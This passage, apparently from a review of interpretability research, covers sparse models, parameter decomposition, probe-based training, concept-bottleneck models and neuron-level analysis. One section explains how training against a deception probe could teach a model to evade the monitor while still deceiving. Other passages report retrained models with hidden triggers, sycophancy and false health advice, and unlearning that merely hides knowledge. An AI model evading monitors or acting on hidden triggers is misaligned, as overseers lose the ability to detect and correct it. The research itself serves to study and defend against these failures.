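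Yan and colleagues found that this method reproduced a model as well as transcoders did while using less than 1% of the data and producing circuits with fewer active connections. They applied it to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, far more than OpenAI's sparse models, but the rest of the network remained dense. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices together and had to retrain the nonzero values because the small errors added up. The approach follows the first of the two routes OpenAI had named and seems to need less compute than bridges. Having few connections does not show that its units correspond to concepts.

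*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) returned to sparse activations, the constraint that Anthropic had given up. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only 8 fire for each token. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's individual predictions.

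The sparse model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model it matches. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's experiment failed partly for lack of neurons, although simple children's stories also contain far fewer concepts than the text Anthropic used. Because the sparse model's true units are known, it can also be used to test dictionary learning. The directions a transcoder learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the directions the real neurons write, compared with 0.47 for an SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match. Neither tool recovered the model's own parts very closely, even with the dictionary set to the right size and sparsity.

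### One project within OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger weight-sparse model as of December 2026. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, lists the same limit and the same high cost. OpenAI may have made unreleased progress, but nothing public shows that the method has moved closer to the GPT-3 level that Gao set as a goal.

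The project also never changed the whole company's direction. Six people wrote the paper, and OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team kept using autoencoders. Dan Mossing, the paper's senior author, leads that team, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025). Less than three weeks after the sparse models came out, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) used an autoencoder with about 2 million features to look for the causes of bad behaviour in two retrained models. One had learned to give false health information, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

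Their earlier work on the toxic persona identified features that became more active after retraining, but such features do not necessarily cause anything. The new method uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each feature raised the probability of a bad answer relative to a good one to the same prompt. It found more features that could steer the models towards or away from the behaviour. To the researchers' surprise, the same feature ranked first in both cases. They called it "provocative" because it was linked to words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". A related OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports features with the opposite role, also found with a 2-million-feature autoencoder.

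The sparse transformers gave OpenAI a much fuller view of how a model worked than the autoencoder had, but they could do little more than complete Python, while the autoencoder had been applied to a model that people were using. When OpenAI needed to explain the behaviour of its most capable systems in 2026, it also looked for help outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's own AI had caused security breaches.

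## Startups: Goodfire's changes of method and Guide Labs' interpretable models

Goodfire first sold a kind of tool that the large companies were still studying. In 2024 it trained sparse autoencoders on Meta's open Llama models and offered them to customers through its Ember service. A customer could find a feature by its label, turn it up or down, and see how the model's answers changed. Goodfire presented this as more precise than rewording a prompt, but the *AxBench* steering results later cast doubt on that advantage.

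In 2025 Goodfire took up parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. In early 2026 it began to promote a third idea, using interpretability to shape how models are trained. Goodfire mostly added these methods to its older ones rather than replacing them. It also reproduced Anthropic's attribution graphs. Its training experiments rely on probes, and by autumn 2026 some of its researchers were studying ordinary neurons.

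### From activations to weights

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey gave several reasons for moving away from dictionary learning. A dictionary leaves out how features are arranged relative to one another, and it splits features more finely as it grows. It also breaks up a network's representations, which need not correspond to the parts of the network that carry out its computation. Braun and Sharkey had been among the first to try dictionary learning with SAEs on language models. Bushnaq and Braun did most of the work for the paper at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, before they joined Goodfire.

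Parameter decomposition is based on the assumption that a network uses only some of its machinery on any one input. For example, a model completing a French sentence probably has little need for the machinery that lets it close brackets in Python. If so, it should be possible to split the weights into components that add up to the original weights, where each component is as simple as possible and the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

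The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, dates from January 2025. Each component was a set of weights as large as the network's own. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It added up the k components with the highest estimates, ran the network again with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output. A penalty also pushed each component's matrices towards a simpler form.

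The method worked on toy networks, but only within a narrow range of settings. A hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. Researchers had to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real model uses on a sentence. The method also relied on gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change and can poorly predict what happens when a component is removed. The simplicity penalty shrank the components, which made it harder for them to add up to the original weights.

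### Importance and random masks

The stochastic version of June 2025 begins with much smaller components. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C terms:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term, or component, is a rank-one matrix. Given a vector of activations a, it computes the number v·a and outputs the vector u multiplied by that number, so it reads from one direction and writes to another. If the original matrix has a thousand rows and a thousand columns, storing a component takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The method can use more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows it to separate computations in superposition.

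The three-colour network from the beginning shows what a good decomposition would look like. Its matrix has two rows and three columns, and each column is the arrow for one colour. The natural components are three matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros everywhere else. When only red is present, the network multiplies the green and blue columns by zero, and the ReLU sets the green and blue readouts to zero whether those columns are there or not. Weakening or removing either or both of them therefore wouldn't change the output, while removing the red column would destroy it.

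Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into a definition. A component is unimportant on an input to the extent that one can remove it, fully or partly, and leave the output unchanged. Testing every combination of removals would take forever, so a very small network attached to each component learns to predict its importance, g, from the number v·a. The importance runs from 0 to 1. In training, the method multiplies each component by a random mask:

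m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each component. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with an importance of 0.95 loses at most 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from full to zero.

Removing all the unimportant components at once can miss components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tried that would class both as unimportant, even though the network is using them. With independent random masks, the two no longer cancel and the output has an average squared error of 1.5, so training has to raise their importance.

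The full loss has four terms:

Loss = (mean squared difference between W and the sum of its components) + β₁D(all layers masked) + β₂D(one layer masked) + β₃Σgᵖ

D measures how far the masked network's output is from the original's. The third term repeats the second with masks on only one layer at a time, because masking every layer at once makes training noisy. The last term adds up the importances, each raised to a power p, and pushes them towards zero, so a component keeps a high importance only if masking it would damage the output. Without this term, the method could give every component an importance of 1 and never mask anything. The β values weight the terms.

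The penalty applies to the importances, not the sizes of the weights, so it does not shrink the components the way an L1 penalty shrinks an SAE's features. There is also no k to choose, although β₃ still needs tuning.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

The first test was the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with five features in two dimensions. Of the 20 components the researchers allowed, five each came to represent one column of the matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The method also succeeded with 40 features in ten dimensions. In both cases the components pointed in the right directions to three decimal places, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. The attribution-based version had made the components about 10% too short.

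A second test added an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, to the middle of the same network. A transcoder trained on such a step could keep improving its sparsity by learning ever narrower features, though the network has no narrow mechanisms there. The stochastic method used two components for a two-dimensional identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it, while the attribution-based version failed on this network.

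The third test is harder to interpret. A network with 50 neurons has to compute y = x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. The method split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one per input, each spread over many neurons. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 components that were nearly always needed together, effectively forming one large block. The attribution-based version had found 100 separate components in that matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier answer was wrong because of a badly chosen k, and they have good reasons, including a closer match to the original network. But they had not been sure beforehand which answer was correct, so the test had no known mechanism to recover for that matrix.

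They got similar results when they spread the neurons over two or three layers, though these results depended on the random starting point. In every network, they could also see which components belonged together. That grouping isn't visible in a language model, where a single mechanism might well involve many components in several layers.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

By 2026 researchers had applied the method to a real, though small, language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. It left out the token embeddings, which account for more than half of the model's parameters.

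The new version makes two main changes. Random masking rarely produces the most damaging combination, so the new version also searches for the masks that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them. It also adds a second penalty on components that are often important, to make the method less likely to merge unrelated mechanisms into one. The result had about 10,000 working components, and an average token needed 205 of them.

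| Components used | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant components removed | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column gives the point in its training at which the original model predicted text equally well. Goodfire's 12% is low, but it is close to the result for OpenAI's largest autoencoder, which brought GPT-4 down to about 10% by replacing the activations at a single layer, whereas Goodfire replaced the weights of every layer. The comparison is only rough because the two models differ so much in size.

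The deliberately damaging masks gave a worse result. After 20 steps of search, the masked model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions were unrelated to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, since a search can exploit random interference between components that the model isn't using. They also don't know how much resistance is enough. This matters because they want to explain a model input by input and then combine the explanations, which works only if the components left out of one explanation don't disturb it when another explanation brings them back.

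At equal sparsity, the components reproduced the model better than transcoders did when each method used its usual training objective. Much of this advantage seems to have come from the difference in objectives. The researchers had trained the components to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they tried a range of objectives for both, the components no longer had a clear advantage, though the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they were trained on. A language model judged the parts from both methods about equally coherent, as long as the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

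The evidence on splitting is clearer. When the researchers allowed eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

Parameter decomposition also applies to attention, which Anthropic's attribution graphs leave unexplained. In the second layer of Goodfire's model, one component that forms queries and one that forms keys together direct attention to recent tokens. The pair works across several heads, but one head does this most strongly, so a researcher studying the model head by head would probably have attributed the behavior to that head. Of the query components the team removed, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

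The model gives a closing angle bracket a 55% probability after the text "< u , v". Removing two MLP components reduces this to 5% and makes other kinds of closing bracket more likely than the angle bracket. The researchers found a circuit of 14 components that predicts the bracket when everything else is switched off, but it fails completely when a search chooses which other components to switch back on. A circuit that could withstand such a search had 162 components, and it was for the same bracket earlier in the text.

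Goodfire had hoped that describing a model in terms of its weights would make precise edits possible, and the paper includes a first attempt. The researchers picked a component that is active on the opening character of emoticons and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard light retraining method achieved the same result with fewer side effects when it had 947 examples. With only ten examples, retraining had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers describe the case as cherry-picked, and it illustrates a possible use of the method more than it shows that the method is the best tool.

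### Using a model's internals to train it

Goodfire calls its third approach intentional design. Researchers use measurements of an ordinary model's internals to train it to behave differently. Unlike interpretable training, this approach does not aim to make the model's parts readable, and the model may be no easier to interpret afterwards.

Goodfire's stated reason is the resources that feedback requires. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, works well for mathematics and code because a program can easily check the answers. Checking every fact in a long answer takes far more resources. Yet a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when the model is bad at expressing this in words, and a probe can read that information with very little computation.

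In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this on hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answers, and a second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the retraction or correction, and that score is the main part of the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, labeled the probes' training data using web search.

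The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The researchers divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from Gemma hallucinating less in the first place.
- 35 points came from placing the corrections in the answer while Gemma was still writing it, after which it made fewer mistakes.
- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

Most of the effect therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model, since the trained model alone achieved only the 10% reduction. Training contributed more to the complete system, which achieved 58%, compared with only about 31% for an untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and corrections. Reaching 58% also required sampling 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and using the reward probes to choose between them, though the reduction was only slightly smaller without this step.

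Used alone, the trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scoring 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections, the choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than when Gemma rated its own corrections. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, though the team checked many of the labels by hand.

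### Training against a monitor

Many safety researchers dislike this kind of training because probes are also useful for monitoring. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever a probe detects no deception. The model can earn the reward either by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way the probe misses, and training will favour whichever is easier to learn. In the second case, the model still deceives but the probe no longer detects it, so the training appears to have succeeded.

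Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they take the readings from a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a correction, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe examines the frozen copy's activations. The trained model therefore can't increase its reward by changing its internal representations alone. It has to change what it writes, and a further part of the reward requires the text to be legible and on topic. After training, the reward probes chose corrections equally well from either model's activations, as one would expect if training had not led the trained model to evade them. The researchers conclude that doing the task was easier than evading the probe in this case, but say more optimisation might change that.

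The frozen copy seems a good defence against hidden representations, but less clearly one against persuasive text, since a false correction that the original Gemma would treat as plausible should still score well. Gemini's independent grading would have exposed this problem if it were widespread. But the run lasted only 360 steps and dealt with factual mistakes, which a model has no particular incentive to conceal, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training a much more capable model for longer against a deception probe.

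### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, another startup, has built its business on interpretable training. Julius Adebayo, who supervised its Steerling-8B project, was the first author of a 2018 study which found that some popular ways of explaining a network's outputs fail basic sanity checks. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to probes and SAEs, arguing that nobody trained the model to make such explanations valid. Their alternative, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, which Guide Labs offers to users through a product called Clarity. The model fills in blocks of 64 blank tokens over several steps instead of writing strictly from left to right.

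To build a list of concepts, the company first collected hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 named concepts. It then trained an annotator that labelled about 11 billion passages. In a small blind study, people rated how well each name fitted the words associated with a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

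Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer. Just before the output, a concept module splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The second, u, is the same kind of sum over about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the other two fail to capture. The model's score for a possible next token y is the dot product of h with that token's own vector w, so it divides in the same way:

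score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w

One can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the labelled concepts, leaving as little as possible in the remainder, and keeping the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information.

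The division is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever is missing, which is also why Anthropic's local replacement models match the original exactly. The more important measure is how much passes through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 0.876 for the base model, but this combines named and unnamed concepts. If the named concepts add 1 to a score, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, and it stays the same if the named concepts add 6 and the unnamed ones 1. So about an eighth of the total goes through the remainder, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the rest a user could read by name.

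The concept names may also be less exact than they look. Because training rewards good predictions, a model can use a named concept to carry information unrelated to its name. Guide Labs tried to prevent this by replacing the model's own estimates with the correct labels for part of the training. After Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, the company's measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

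Giving concepts their own directions was not enough to make Steerling-8B controllable either. When the team first tried to steer it by adding a concept's direction, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. The model's training had not included such interventions. The team added short training phases to teach it to respond to them, and a combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Putting the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

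### The cost in capability

Guide Labs reports a far smaller penalty for making its model interpretable than OpenAI did for its weight-sparse transformers, but it constrained only the last step, whereas OpenAI constrained every connection in the network. The module shows users that a concept such as contract law raised the probability of a word, but not how the transformer's layers arrived at that concept.

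To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute. They found that the module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with compute, rather than a growing penalty. They note that part of the trend comes from the module's share of each model, which falls from 89% at 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models waste much of their capacity on the module, so larger ones appear to catch up quickly.

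For the full-size model, they compared average test scores with those of other groups' models. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

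The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other models, close to the 10% that Guide Labs advertises, and the instruction-following version scores about 26% below. None of the other models is newer than early 2025, so "competitive" here refers to a comparison with models that were already old when Steerling-8B came out.

These gaps don't cleanly measure how much interpretability reduces capability, because the other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to the concepts, such as hiding too much of the text late in training and including too little mathematics and code, and it only partly made up for them afterwards. However, when the team tested a version without the unreadable remainder, the model lost enough capability that the team kept the remainder. A second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data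 and training but no concept module would show how much of the gap comes from the module. Guide Labs made that comparison only at smaller sizes.

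## The claim that ordinary neurons are already readable

Dictionary learning and interpretable training are both based on the belief that people can't make much sense of an ordinary model's neurons. In 2026, several groups tested this and found neurons much easier to work with than most researchers had assumed. If they are right, researchers could study a model directly, without training a second network to interpret it or accepting a weaker model that is easier to read.

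### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, compared neurons with SAE features as building blocks for circuits. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "The parents" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "are" than with "is". Harder versions put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four tasks, the researchers scored every neuron's contribution to the choice of verb on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences. They kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

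To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured the preference for the right verb, m:

Faithfulness = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 5 points, and by 1 point with everything averaged. A circuit that scores 4.8 points alone has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. If the circuit is good, the rest of the model should have a faithfulness close to 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

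Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than SAE features, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. One was to use the outputs of an MLP layer, which come after its second matrix, instead of the neurons in the middle. The layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training for features to line up with neurons, but no similar pressure applies to the outputs. Switching from the outputs to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

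The other choice was the scoring method. Integrated Gradients, the usual method, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and averages the gradients along the way. It is slow and often noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds attention and normalisation fixed, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do. RelP also freezes part of the nonlinear function, so it needs one gradient calculation instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons for each token, and the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features closed.

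The connections were harder to prune. When the researchers started with 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they still needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, compared with nine in OpenAI's string-closing circuit.

They also repeated Anthropic's best-known example, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, on the chat version of Llama. RelP identified 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. When the researchers changed the activations of one group at a time, five of the six changed the model's answer in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named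 the capitals of other states. Steering a single neuron in layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals, switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a clear role in the model's reasoning. It also shows a gap in Anthropic's earlier case, because Ameisen and colleagues had compared their transcoders only with neurons chosen by how active they were, not by a gradient method like the one they used for features. But the 23 neurons were selected because their descriptions were good, so the example provides little evidence about whether anyone could read the other 234. Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as their first limitation.

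### The cat, the car and the dogs

The belief that neurons mix unrelated things comes largely from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying its neurons and concluded in *Zoom In* (2020) that the typical one was understandable. They also described exceptions, the most famous of which was the cat and car neuron. When they adjusted images to make it fire as strongly as possible, the results contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry cat legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers explicitly ruled out a subtle feature common to them all.

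Their other main piece of evidence was a circuit. In one of the network's later layers, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. Since the network had already isolated cars in one neuron, the mixing could hardly be due to difficulty telling cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues proposed that the network mixes features so that it needs fewer neurons. They called this superposition, and it became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons.

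Nick Cammarata, the second author, has since moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and others misread this evidence. He now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026).

If a network combines things in one neuron only because they don't interfere, many other combinations would have worked almost as well. A researcher then learns almost nothing from which things the neuron responds to, and has to untangle the network with a tool such as an SAE. If the things have something in common, the neuron computes a single property that is useful in several places, and a researcher can learn what it is. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of what had looked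 like arbitrary packing. On this view, a dog detector that also fires for cars would be detecting something that dogs and cars share.

A V shape could plausibly explain why the neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, but it would also have to explain the response to legs. Almost any two objects share some shape, so an explanation found afterwards is weak evidence until it predicts something new. To check their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and confirmed that each neuron fired only near the angle it was supposed to detect. Plain V shapes could test Cammarata's reading of the cat and car neuron in the same way.

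### InceptionV1 retrained

Cammarata's best argument is an experiment. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the result look worse than it was. Researchers have since improved the design of deep networks to help the later layers learn, rather than to make them interpretable. Cammarata reports that with such improvements, and with the same network size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable and the network is broadly legible throughout.

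If a shortage of neurons had made the last layer hard to read, it should have stayed hard to read after retraining, because the retrained network has no more neurons and just as much to learn. So the experiment is strong evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's last layer. That layer has 1,024 units and the network chooses among 1,000 categories, so it could give each category its own unit. The experiment is weaker evidence about language models, because nobody can make a similar list of everything a language model has to represent.

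The field began by studying networks directly and turned to learned dictionaries only because the networks seemed too tangled. If they aren't, Cammarata argues, researchers can go back to studying neurons and connections, and use large numbers of AI agents to run the experiments. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but also writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

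### One main job

For language models, the essay's central number is an estimate that about 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job. The word needs some explanation. A ReLU neuron is either positive or zero, but most recent language models use neurons that multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The vectors g and u are learned. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that maps an input z to z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first reading works as a gate. When the gate reading is positive, the second reading sets the sign of the activation. If the gate reading is 3 and the second is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If they are −3 and −2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector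 w by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

Each neuron therefore has a positive and a negative pole, which push the residual stream in opposite directions. Cammarata counts the poles separately, so a neuron with a positive pole for Colorado and a negative one for French verbs would count as two readable poles rather than one confusing neuron. This seems fair, because later layers receive opposite signals from the two, but it gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would. If 90% of poles were readable, and the readability of a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be readable in 81% of neurons.

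In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It claims that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that these descriptions predict when the neurons fire.

For the first claim, the researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP layer into many small ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few for each token. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A researcher could therefore ignore most of the activity and still account for most of the predictions.

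The test's count omits most of the layer, which the router had already excluded before the pruning began, and the shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers did not prune. The choice of model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary dense models, and that the difference is larger when the router chooses fewer experts.

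A 2.9% rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 0.4% was equivalent to losing 18% of the training, and a rise of about 5% to losing 73%, though larger models may not follow the same curve. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning by putting back the activations in which both readings are negative. These are usually weak, so removing the weakest activations probably harms reasoning more than the average loss suggests.

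For the second claim, the researchers looked at why a neuron fires as well as when. They traced the small circuit behind each firing and grouped similar circuits into "modes". Two texts that seem unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had one mode, and the rest had either one dominant mode or several. One neuron, for example, fires mainly for Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers also ran the analysis on random directions, as a baseline for how tidy the modes would look if neurons were no different from other directions.

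AI agents wrote the descriptions for the third claim. One test used each description to predict whether a text was one on which the neuron fires or a random one, and the predictions were right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, and predictions from its description are right for 95% of the tokens on which it fires and 95% of the rest. In a million tokens, there would be 950 correctly predicted firings and almost 50,000 false ones, so only about 2% of the predicted firings would be real. The study also includes harder tests, such as simulating how strongly a neuron will respond and writing new text to activate it.

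Other researchers have instead written several descriptions for each neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the view that many neurons respond to distinct patterns. Its AI agents split a neuron's activity into simpler parts, describe each part, and revise the descriptions by checking them against the neuron's real activations. On three open models, these descriptions predicted activations better than one description written in a single pass. A neuron can have one main job and several small ones, so the result is compatible with a claim about *main* jobs, but it suggests that describing only the main job leaves out something that affects when the neuron fires.

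### What a neuron adds

Most of this work begins with the texts that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published on November 23, 2026, Shone and Dunlap instead began by asking what each neuron contributes to the model's output. Shone did the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Judging a neuron by its outputs can give a different answer from judging it by its inputs. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases, it promotes the output "John". From its inputs alone, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and its automatic description doesn't help.

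Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), to read what a neuron adds. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is a sensible test of superposition, because each pole of a neuron can only add more or less of the same vector. If that vector stood for both cats and cars, the neuron would add some "car" every time it responded to a cat, and other neurons would have to cancel it. A low rate suggests that this rarely happens. However, the result depends on the J-lens, and a second concept that the lens fails to show isn't counted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that noise corrupts the original version of the lens, and their improved version also filters out spurious words.

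Shone and Dunlap also examined two other reasons researchers had given up on neurons. One was that a model's representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Anthropic's crosscoder work had found that the directions of most features drift considerably between layers. The two results may be compatible, since a direction can move a good deal and still be recognisable, but they have different implications for research. If meanings stay roughly fixed, there is less need for a special dictionary to connect the layers.

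The remaining objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, and they accept that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons that mattered generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone could therefore read how the model recalls the fact, though removing it would still be difficult.

### Neurons against trained tools

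Shone and Dunlap (2026) published a second study the same day, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, on whether readable neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readings. The researchers then used these neurons to detect harmful text and steer models, without further training or labelled examples.

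As detectors, the neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same with SAEs, whose features also did worse than trained probes. This result counts less against neurons, because they are already part of the model, while an SAE has to be trained separately. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. An auditor with no labelled data and no dictionary could therefore reasonably start with neurons.

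The more original results concern retrained models. A retrained model keeps the original's neurons in the same places, so researchers can compare the two versions neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had hidden triggers, models made broadly malicious by narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The retraining had reused the neurons' existing functions, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

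They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through a mechanism much like a hidden trigger. This finding is useful for safety whichever side is right about superposition, because a company might rely on such a method before releasing a model.

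### More neurons per token

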